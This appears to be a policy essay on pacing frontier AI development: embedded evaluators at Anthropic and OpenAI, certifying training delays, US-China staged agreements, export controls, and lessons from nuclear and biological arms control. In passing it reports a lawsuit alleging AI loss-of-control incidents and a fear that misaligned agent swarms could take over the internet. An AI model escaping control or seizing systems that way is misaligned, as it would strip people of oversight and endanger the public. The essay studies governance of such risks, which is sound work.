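Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

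Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations and the questions they would study. But he noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is what matters most for a training limit. He also reported that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired thought the terms would make it easy to hide things. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, and thezvi worries that the firings will make other employees cautious about talking to the assessors.

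OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary agreement in September and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord covers more developers than Amodei's proposal but commits each to less, because a company could honour the pledge with a short review of a single topic.

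The law could make outside checks compulsory. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though as passed it did not require them to hire any. From these disclosures, a rival could learn something about a company's procedures but almost nothing about whether a training run had stopped. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws seem to have recognized the limits of those laws. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they urged the laboratories to coordinate, calling joint initiatives to pace development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

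The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist and colleagues. The government would have more information, but it would come from the companies themselves. A government can also sue, which can force a company to hand over documents that no evaluator was allowed to see, though usually long after the events. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

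### What an evaluator could certify about a delayed run

Six people may be enough to verify whether a large training run has begun, even if they are too few to judge whether Anthropic is safe. Suppose the company plans another delay and shows an evaluator the schedule, the chips it has reserved and the records of jobs on its clusters. The evaluator could then publicly certify what start date was planned when she first saw the schedule, that no pre-training job above an agreed size had run since then, and when the run finally began.

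She could read the job records once a week rather than watch constantly. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a week, so a secret run could get no further than about a quarter of the way to 10^26 FLOP before she had a chance to see it. She would also need the company's cloud bills, in case it had rented chips elsewhere.

Her certificate would address the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run the company postponed in November. It would not show whether that date had been realistic, why managers changed it, or how much the company's smaller experiments had improved its methods in the meantime. To judge whether the extra weeks had made the model safer, the evaluator would need the wider access and expertise that Krell doubts six people can use well.

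Anthropic's current terms nearly allow this. According to UA.News, Anthropic may redact three categories of information: customer data, legal advice and model architecture. The date of a run falls into none of them. But the company describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, so it would be wise to agree on the certificate's wording before the delay starts.

METR would have to publish much faster than it does now. Its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 5 November, more than two months later. That delay may be reasonable for a careful study of risk, but at that pace a six-week pause would end before a rival learned it was real.

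OpenAI's present terms would make such a certificate difficult to issue. METR can sample checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run, which might show when that run was active but not whether another had started. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that training had restarted on a certain day, Apollo might have to wait for OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could at least report that.

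### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the visit

METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Donors cover its remaining costs. This removes the usual worry about auditors who depend on their clients' fees, but METR still depends on the companies for access, which it cannot buy. A company may offer narrower access to an evaluator that has published a damaging report.

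Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Social ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, which is a more serious problem for a training limit.

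Who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays her. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal supervisor, but they cannot replace an examiner they dislike. If rivals agree to a limit, the simplest improvement would be to let them approve each other's evaluators, since they are the ones who need convincing. OpenAI and Google could agree on who certifies Anthropic's delay, and Anthropic could do the same for theirs. The contract could also require the evaluator to announce immediately if the company withdrew her access, so that it could not remove her secretly.

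### Domestic rivals and rival states

Anthropic and OpenAI, both American developers, already have much of what verification would require. METR has agreed to work at both companies, and each can sue over a leaked secret or a broken contract in courts whose rulings bind the other. If Congress made embedded evaluators compulsory, no company would lose an advantage by admitting them.

Evaluators can also make a race worse if they reveal too much before any limit exists. METR's November finding about the speed-up at Anthropic alarmed people who worry about recursive self-improvement, but every competitor could also learn from it how far ahead Anthropic might get. There is no evidence that any of them sped up in response. Evaluators could promptly report in public whether a company is keeping a commitment, while withholding detailed measurements of its progress.

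None of this reassures Beijing. METR is an American organisation with friends in American laboratories, and a Chinese evaluator could hardly expect employee-like access to Anthropic. Goldstein cites a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Whether or not that report is true, neither government is likely to give the other's experts such access to a company that does this kind of work. Washington would be just as unwilling to trust evaluators chosen by a Chinese developer. An American company can pledge to pause if its Chinese rivals verifiably do the same, but no one can judge whether they have until the two governments agree on inspectors, or on instruments that both can trust.

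## Exchanging limits for other commitments in stages

The United States and China are unlikely to begin by admitting each other's inspectors to their most advanced data centres, but they can trade many other things first. In a staged exchange, the two sides can give different things. One might register its chips in return for access to foreign hardware, for example. A limit on training might come only near the end.

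### What a training limit depends on

Without some of these other commitments, a limit is worth little. The rest mainly make it easier to agree on one.

| Commitment | Does a training limit depend on it? | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Yes. A rival could steal the paused developer's best model | Before |
| Domestic law | Yes, between states. A government cannot promise that its companies will stop unless it can make them | Before |
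| Incident reporting | No, but it lets each side ask about a suspected breach before accusing the other | Before |
| Bans on narrow dangerous uses | No | Before |
| Testing before release | Only if the limit is a capability threshold. A compute cap works without it | Before or with |
| Export controls | Partly. Scarce chips make a secret run slower, but the controls also give a rival less reason to join | Before, then relaxed as the rival complies |
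| Shared benefits | Only if the weaker side would otherwise refuse | With or after |

Weight security is the clearest precondition for limits on training. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of B and pauses for six months while B continues at the same speed. If B can't steal A's weights, it catches up as the pause ends. If B steals A's best model on the first day, it catches up immediately and is six months ahead when A resumes. A pause also gives thieves more time, because A's existing model stays valuable for longer when A isn't training a successor.

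A can improve its own security without B's consent, so it doesn't need to bargain for that. It could, for example, cap the rate at which data leaves each pod of chips at what the pod needs to send text. At the 400 kilobytes a second in the earlier example, a thief would need 58 days to copy a trillion-weight model from one pod. But a thief who controlled every pod at a site with 100,000 chips could copy it in under two hours, so A would still need to keep intruders out of the wider network.

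Good security does not stop distillation either, because a paused developer usually continues to sell access to its models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as misuse before either could promise to prevent it.

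### Amodei's three steps and four levels

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes closer to a staged plan than anything else a frontier developer has published. It starts with embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard compliance is to verify.

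Amodei writes that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", and that some may be much harder than others. This flexibility would let Anthropic admit evaluators without waiting for Google or Beijing. But it also means that the plan sets no consequence for a party that fails to take a step.

The second step faces a legal obstacle because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. This is probably part of what Amodei means when he says some forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Companies can still set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, and he wants them to.

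For the third step, he suggests four levels of agreement, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

1. A ban on using AI to help make biological weapons.
2. Compulsory testing of powerful models before release, for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. A full global pause, which he considers unlikely because verifying it would be extremely difficult.

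Amodei took the first of these to the UN Security Council on 23 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Even this may be too ambitious. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, had already dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality.

A more practical version would regulate the companies that make DNA and RNA to order, rather than the models. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes that both countries require these suppliers to screen their orders. A supplier would compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, then fill, delay or refuse the order. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, so a purely American rule would leave a large gap. ChinaTalk considers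 screening relatively easy to verify and thinks neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. However, a successful screening agreement would be weak evidence that either government would admit inspectors to a data centre, where it has much more to hide.

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, objects to Amodei's middle step. In *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, it argues that governance of risks this large must extend beyond one coalition. It wants a UN General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability, and a body with authority beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. A UN process would have wider legitimacy, but only a few countries have frontier developers to restrain, and it would probably be slower than talks between the two countries that matter most.

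### The November principles

By November, Amodei was concentrating on domestic law. In the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. (The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days described earlier.)

The principles set no explicit order, but some depend on others. Risk assessments, audits and evaluators produce information, while the speed limit and pacing restrict what a company may do. A regulator could hardly enforce the restrictions without the information, so it would make sense for Congress to put the reporting duties into effect first, even if it passed everything in one law.

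Thezvi adds that Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the law. Thezvi agrees with both points but doubts that the reporting duties would accomplish much, because a company could evade them by writing a risk report that satisfied the rules without revealing much.

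Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, criticized Amodei for spending pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports. He also expects rules aimed at companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition. A staged law could partly address his concerns by letting the regulator collect information first and requiring a new vote before it could stop training.

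### Whether to keep the export controls or trade them

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei's policy requests already included chip controls in June. In September he called for stronger action against smuggling, remote Chinese use of overseas data centres, and model theft. In November he said the United States should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". According to thezvi, his requests to Congress include three bills on the subject, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

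His main argument is that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep that lead "as large as possible". In a policy paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic credits the democracies' substantial lead in compute partly to export controls, and warns that Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back some of its competitors.

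Amodei's second argument is that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet between March and September 2027. If he is right, talks that become easier in 2029 or 2031 will come too late to prevent a takeover. Until those talks, the world would have to rely on restraint within democracies and whatever narrow agreements China accepts.

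Opponents of this approach ask why China would cooperate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO's reporters that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on safety looks like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci accepts that the case for these controls may be sound. But he thinks that putting them at the front of a proposed partnership, alongside words like "authoritarian" and "grave danger", leaves little political room to negotiate. He would start from what both countries stand to lose.

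The case for offering to relax the controls is strongest as part of a bargain. *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. On this view, the controls are valuable partly because the United States could give them up in exchange for pacing.

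That brings the two camps closer than they sound, because the United States cannot get anything in return for lifting a restriction that does not work. If smugglers can bring China anywhere near the 33,000 chips estimated earlier for three months of 2025, an American offer of 30,000 legal chips is worth much less. Stricter enforcement now would make a later concession worth more, but only if China believes the United States would make it.

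#### Chips that the seller can take back

As the earlier illustration showed, a concession deters cheating when it lasts only as long as the other side complies, so its form matters as much as its size. Exported chips don't meet this condition, because the United States cannot recall them if China breaks the agreement. Chips that Chinese companies rented in a third country would meet it, because the host could monitor their use and switch them off. However, remote access is one of the things Amodei wants to restrict.

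A small rental would change the balance only slightly. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15. If the world had 4 million similar chips, the United States would have 3 million and China 600,000. Renting 30,000 to Chinese companies would raise China's total by 5 per cent, and those chips alone would need almost 17 months to repeat the training of OpenAI's Astra.

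The limit itself may also contain a concession to China. Under a cap on the size of a training run, the United States has to stop at the cap while China can continue until it gets there. China could then draw level without any change to the export controls. A freeze on all new frontier training would preserve the American lead, so China would probably ask for more in return. American negotiators therefore can't decide how much to offer on chips until they know which limit they want.

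### What the two governments have said and agreed

Neither government currently supports a limit on frontier training. The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A day later, he said that efforts to get his administration to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

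Beijing objected to Amodei's terms for slowing down. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China's technology and excluding it from global governance. These objections don't show whether China would accept a limit that came without the export controls. Chinese officials may want the controls lifted more than they want a limit, but an American negotiator couldn't tell from what they have said.

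The two governments nevertheless made a small agreement when Xi visited Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a dialogue that would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching accounts from both governments. Each describes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". If the two governments ever agree on a limit, they will need much more exact definitions.

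Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and establish a direct channel for serious incidents. The governments had announced the channel in September, but two months later Bessent still described it as something to set up.

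The main reported outcome was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This report rests only on Bessent's account to CNBC, as covered in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. It is broader than the two countries' November 2024 agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, but it places no limit on training, and VOA reports nothing about how either side would check compliance.

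This falls short of the second of Amodei's four levels, because sharing advice about tests does not oblige anyone to run them. Two Washington organisations have suggested how the dialogue could go further. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, proposes that the governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that they write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and prepare verification measures. Both governments could do this without promising to slow down, which makes it a plausible next step while Trump remains opposed to a limit.

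### Treaties that start with a halt

Amodei leaves a full pause until last. A halt is the central purpose of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could proceed without risking catastrophe. People could keep using today's beneficial applications in the meantime.

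The treaty combines several commitments that Amodei would keep separate. It caps the scale of training in FLOP, and the parties verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. It also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would slow the efficiency gains that weaken compute caps, but it requires inspectors to judge what researchers are working on, which is harder than counting chips.

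A treaty of this kind suits governments that already fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. It gives other governments nothing smaller to try first. Ending the halt could also cause trouble, because the parties may disagree about when development has become safe.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest model for such an agreement. START had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years. A party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. On the earlier assumptions, after two years of improvements in methods, 40,000 hidden chips could repeat Astra's training in six weeks, so a party that stopped cooperating on the day it gave notice could finish well before the notice expired. An AI treaty would therefore have to keep inspectors in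 place and the limit in force throughout the notice period.

The Korea Times' opinion piece also puts the slowdown first, but to allow time to develop verification, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. Voluntary pledges between laboratories would lead to binding rules and eventually an international enforcement body. Like any plan that puts the limit first, it would have developers slow down before anyone can check whether their rivals have done the same.

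### A schedule of four steps

The schedule below shows how the United States and China might combine these commitments. Neither government has proposed it, and the quantities and dates are illustrative. It begins in January 2027 with measures that require almost no sacrifice from either country and moves to a limit on training.

| Deadline | What each side does | What the other checks | If it fails |
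|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 31 March 2027 | Opens the incident channel and requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | Replies to monthly drills; harmless test orders to every supplier | Both try again for three months, and no chips change hands |
| 2. 30 September 2027 | Registers new AI chips and all data centres above 50 megawatts, and opens one to inspectors. The US lets Chinese companies rent 30,000 chips in a third country | Chip counts at the open sites, compared with factory records | The rental ends and the inspectors leave, but the incident channel stays |
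| 3. 31 March 2028 | Opens the other large sites and starts no run bigger than Astra's for 60 days. The US doubles the rental | Limits on links between chips, job logs, satellite images | The other side may start its run at once, and the rental ends |
| 4. 30 June 2028 | Accepts a one-year, renewable limit on training that tightens as methods improve | All the earlier checks, plus inspections of suspected hidden sites | A question through the channel, an inspection within 30 days, then withdrawal with six months' notice |

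The first step could stall because the United States does not yet have its own rule for screening DNA orders, and China could reasonably wait until it does. The Trump administration scrapped the previous framework and promised a stronger one, and a Senate bill that would force it to act is still under discussion. Testing every supplier is also a lot of work, but testing only a sample would not be enough, because one careless supplier can defeat the whole system.

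At the second step, China has to decide how much of its hardware to reveal. Registering only new chips would spare it from admitting which older ones were smuggled, but would leave many chips unaccounted for. China might also consider 30,000 rented chips too little in return for opening up a data centre. Congress could object that the rental rewards a rival, and the bills Amodei supports might make it harder to offer.

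In step three, both countries restrain their training for the first time. Trump has rejected this kind of measure, and his government would need legal power to stop American companies from starting a run. A country might also choose 60 days in which it had no large run planned, and sceptics suspected Anthropic of doing something similar with its delay. To prevent this, each side would have to show inspectors its training schedule in advance, which companies regard as secret.

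The fourth step is the most likely to fail. If training methods improve threefold a year, a fifth of Astra's compute would be enough to train an equally capable model by mid-2028. The limit would have to be about that low to hold capability at its present level, and 10,000 hidden chips could then exceed it in less than ten months. On the earlier estimate of a 41 per cent chance per year of catching a careful violator, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of finding the site in time. That is well below the 60 per cent needed to make honesty the better choice in the earlier illustration. The deadline also falls in the middle of an American presidential campaign, and the first renewal would come under a new president.

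The parties could improve these odds by finishing sooner. Chip registration does not depend on DNA screening, so they could take the first and second steps together and start the limit by the end of 2027. The limit could then begin at a third of Astra's compute, which 10,000 hidden chips would need almost 17 months to reach. The chance of catching those chips in time would rise to about 52 per cent. To raise it above 60 per cent, the parties would still need a better census of existing chips than the second step provides.

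## What came first in arms control and research moratoria, and how it ended

Nobody has tried such a schedule on AI, but governments and scientists have used all three sequences to restrain other technologies. The table sorts eleven cases by what came first. Its fourth column shows what outsiders could check when the restraint began.

| Order | Restraint | What it limited | Checks at the start | What came later |
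|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit first | Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests | Distant sensors, poor at finding small underground tests | Talks on inspections stalled, and the Soviet Union openly resumed testing |
| Limit first | US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air | Distant sensors, which were adequate | A treaty within two months, still in force; testing moved underground |
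| Limit first | US renunciation of 1969 and Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 | Biological weapons | Almost nothing | No inspections; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Limit first | Recombinant DNA halt, 1974–75 | Some genetic experiments | Published research | Safety rules replaced the halt |
| Limit first | Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Soviet nuclear tests | Distant sensors | The US kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed; joint measurements in 1988 |
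| Limit first | US and Soviet withdrawals, 1991 | Tactical (mostly short-range) nuclear weapons | Very little | Deep cuts, but no treaty or inspections |
| Together, on paper | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Distant sensors with wide margins of error | Both sides observed the limit from 1976; inspection rights came in 1990 |
| Together | INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors and satellites | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the US left in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach |
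| Together | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Inspectors at declared sites | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but some broke the ban |
| Staged | US–North Korea Agreed Framework, 1994 | Plutonium production | Inspectors at the frozen site | Collapse in 2002–03 and a bomb test in 2006 |
| Staged | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment | Inspectors with wide access | The US left in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |

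### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, but its rivals had not finished theirs. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, notes that the moratorium began seven months after the announcement, following many hurried tests.

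President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether cheating could be detected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to find out. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* attributes the offer to both the scientists' findings and the pressure of the Soviet announcement. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the American halt was conditional on Western instruments detecting no Soviet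 explosions.

The three governments therefore stopped testing, relying on a monitoring network that had not been built, and began negotiating over how to build it. By the spring of 1960 they had nearly agreed to ban all but small underground tests, which they would suspend under a further moratorium. They had not settled the number of inspections or the length of that moratorium. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit that might have settled both questions failed.

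The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it was resuming nuclear tests. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, it had tested three weapons by 5 September. A test series takes more than a few days to prepare, so the moratorium had not stopped preparations. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

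Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet negotiator, said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep that advantage. His explanation may have been self-serving, but one would expect it from the weaker side in a halt that applied equally to both.

American officials had worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, but the moratorium ended with a public announcement. Agreement on inspections might have turned the moratorium into a treaty that was harder to leave, but inspectors could not have stopped the Soviet government from leaving.

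### Twenty inspections or three

The argument over inspections was about underground tests, because distant instruments could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle in June 1957 but refused to say how many, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. American negotiators later asked for 20 a year, while the usual Soviet figure was three. The American figure came from a proposal to inspect 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

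These figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, 20 visits would give roughly a 20 per cent chance of catching a given secret test. The table applies the sampling formula from the discussion of training logs to a series of ten secret tests in a year.

| Inspections a year | Who favoured it | Chance of catching one test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
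|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | US, early 1960s | 20% | 89% |
| 8 | US, by late 1962 (8 to 10) | 8% | 57% |
| 5 | Kennedy's lowest figure | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | Soviet Union, at times | 3% | 26% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, by early 1963 the two sides were arguing over a difference of two or three visits a year, which would have changed the odds only moderately. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought the United States was at greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing anyway, were deeply sceptical.

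Confusion over how many inspections the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered made the dispute worse. Soviet officials left meetings with him believing the number was two to four, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The Office of the Historian records that no interpreter was present.

The numbers mattered less than what the inspectors might see. Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would open Soviet society to outsiders. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. For Khrushchev, even an honest inspection posed the danger that Coe and Vaynman's theory describes.

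### The narrower ban of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space.

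Supporters of Osgood's scheme often cite this as their best case, and the speech probably did help. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the previous autumn, the leaders had been corresponding in secret, and Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. The United States and Britain had also drafted a treaty in August 1962 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, so Kennedy's halt revived an agreement that negotiators had already largely written.

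The 1963 test ban was possible because it left out underground tests, which neither side could check without inspectors. When the final talks opened in July, Khrushchev refused to allow even the two or three inspections he had accepted earlier. The parties agreed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that their existing monitoring systems could cover tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so they needed no new system.

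The treaty moved testing underground instead of ending it. The superpowers conducted more than 1,000 underground tests over the following three decades, and the Joint Chiefs had accepted the treaty only on conditions that included further testing. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who said the treaty did little to limit the arms race but helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had originally alarmed the public.

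### The same offer in 1985 and 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times, and it lasted 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during that period. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, trace the American refusal through official records. President Ronald Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and distrusted any halt without verification. They also believed the Soviet Union had rushed through its tests beforehand, so it lost little by stopping. (Readers made the same complaint about Anthropic when they suspected it had just finished pre-training a model before postponing the next one.) Gorbachev had written to Reagan privately only a day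 before announcing the halt publicly, which made the halt look like propaganda.

Better verification would probably not have persuaded Reagan to stop nuclear testing. In December 1985 he decided that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. The following summer the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, but the United States kept testing.

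The halt did some good. Experts from the two governments met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss limits on testing, and in 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Some historians believe Gorbachev's persistence wore down Western suspicion. But his initiative was only one cause of the thaw, and it took years to produce results.

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar commitments. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time in US history.

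Bush did more to prepare the other side than Gorbachev had in 1985. He had Gorbachev briefed and telephoned him before going on television. He also had an easier task, because both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals. A failed coup in August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet weapons, and Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's. Soviet officials feared losing weapons stationed in Central Asia and the Caucasus. An internal estimate also put the savings at 11 billion roubles, which mattered in an economic crisis.

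The nuclear cuts that the United States and Russia made under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were never part of a binding treaty. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as political commitments that nobody could verify, and outsiders still cannot confirm how fully Russia carried out its side. The United States kept warheads for some naval cruise missiles in storage until it decided to retire them in 2010.

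Gorbachev's reply also included another one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time it prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose a matching halt, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has kept to its moratorium since. The Soviet offer was much the same as in 1985, but the United States had since finished building its new weapons and no longer saw Moscow as much of a threat.

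### Biological weapons and gene splicing

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His science advisers had found them slow to act, unreliable and of little use on the battlefield, and the United States had a nuclear arsenal to deter attacks. It began destroying its stocks in 1971, publicised the work, and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but does not provide for routine inspections.

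The Soviet Union then expanded its programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got much better evidence in 1989, 17 years after the signing, when a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent years trying to add a verification system to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

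American openness did little to prevent this. Bidgood and Revill cite a senior Russian academic who said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. The convention also gave neither side the right to inspect the other, which can hardly have helped. The United States was still not badly exposed, because it had given up weapons it considered nearly useless and kept the ones it relied on.

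Scientists had more success with a limit they set themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The letter covered experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins among bacteria, and those using genes from tumour viruses. Nobody inspected laboratories, but as far as is publicly known, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as fears faded.

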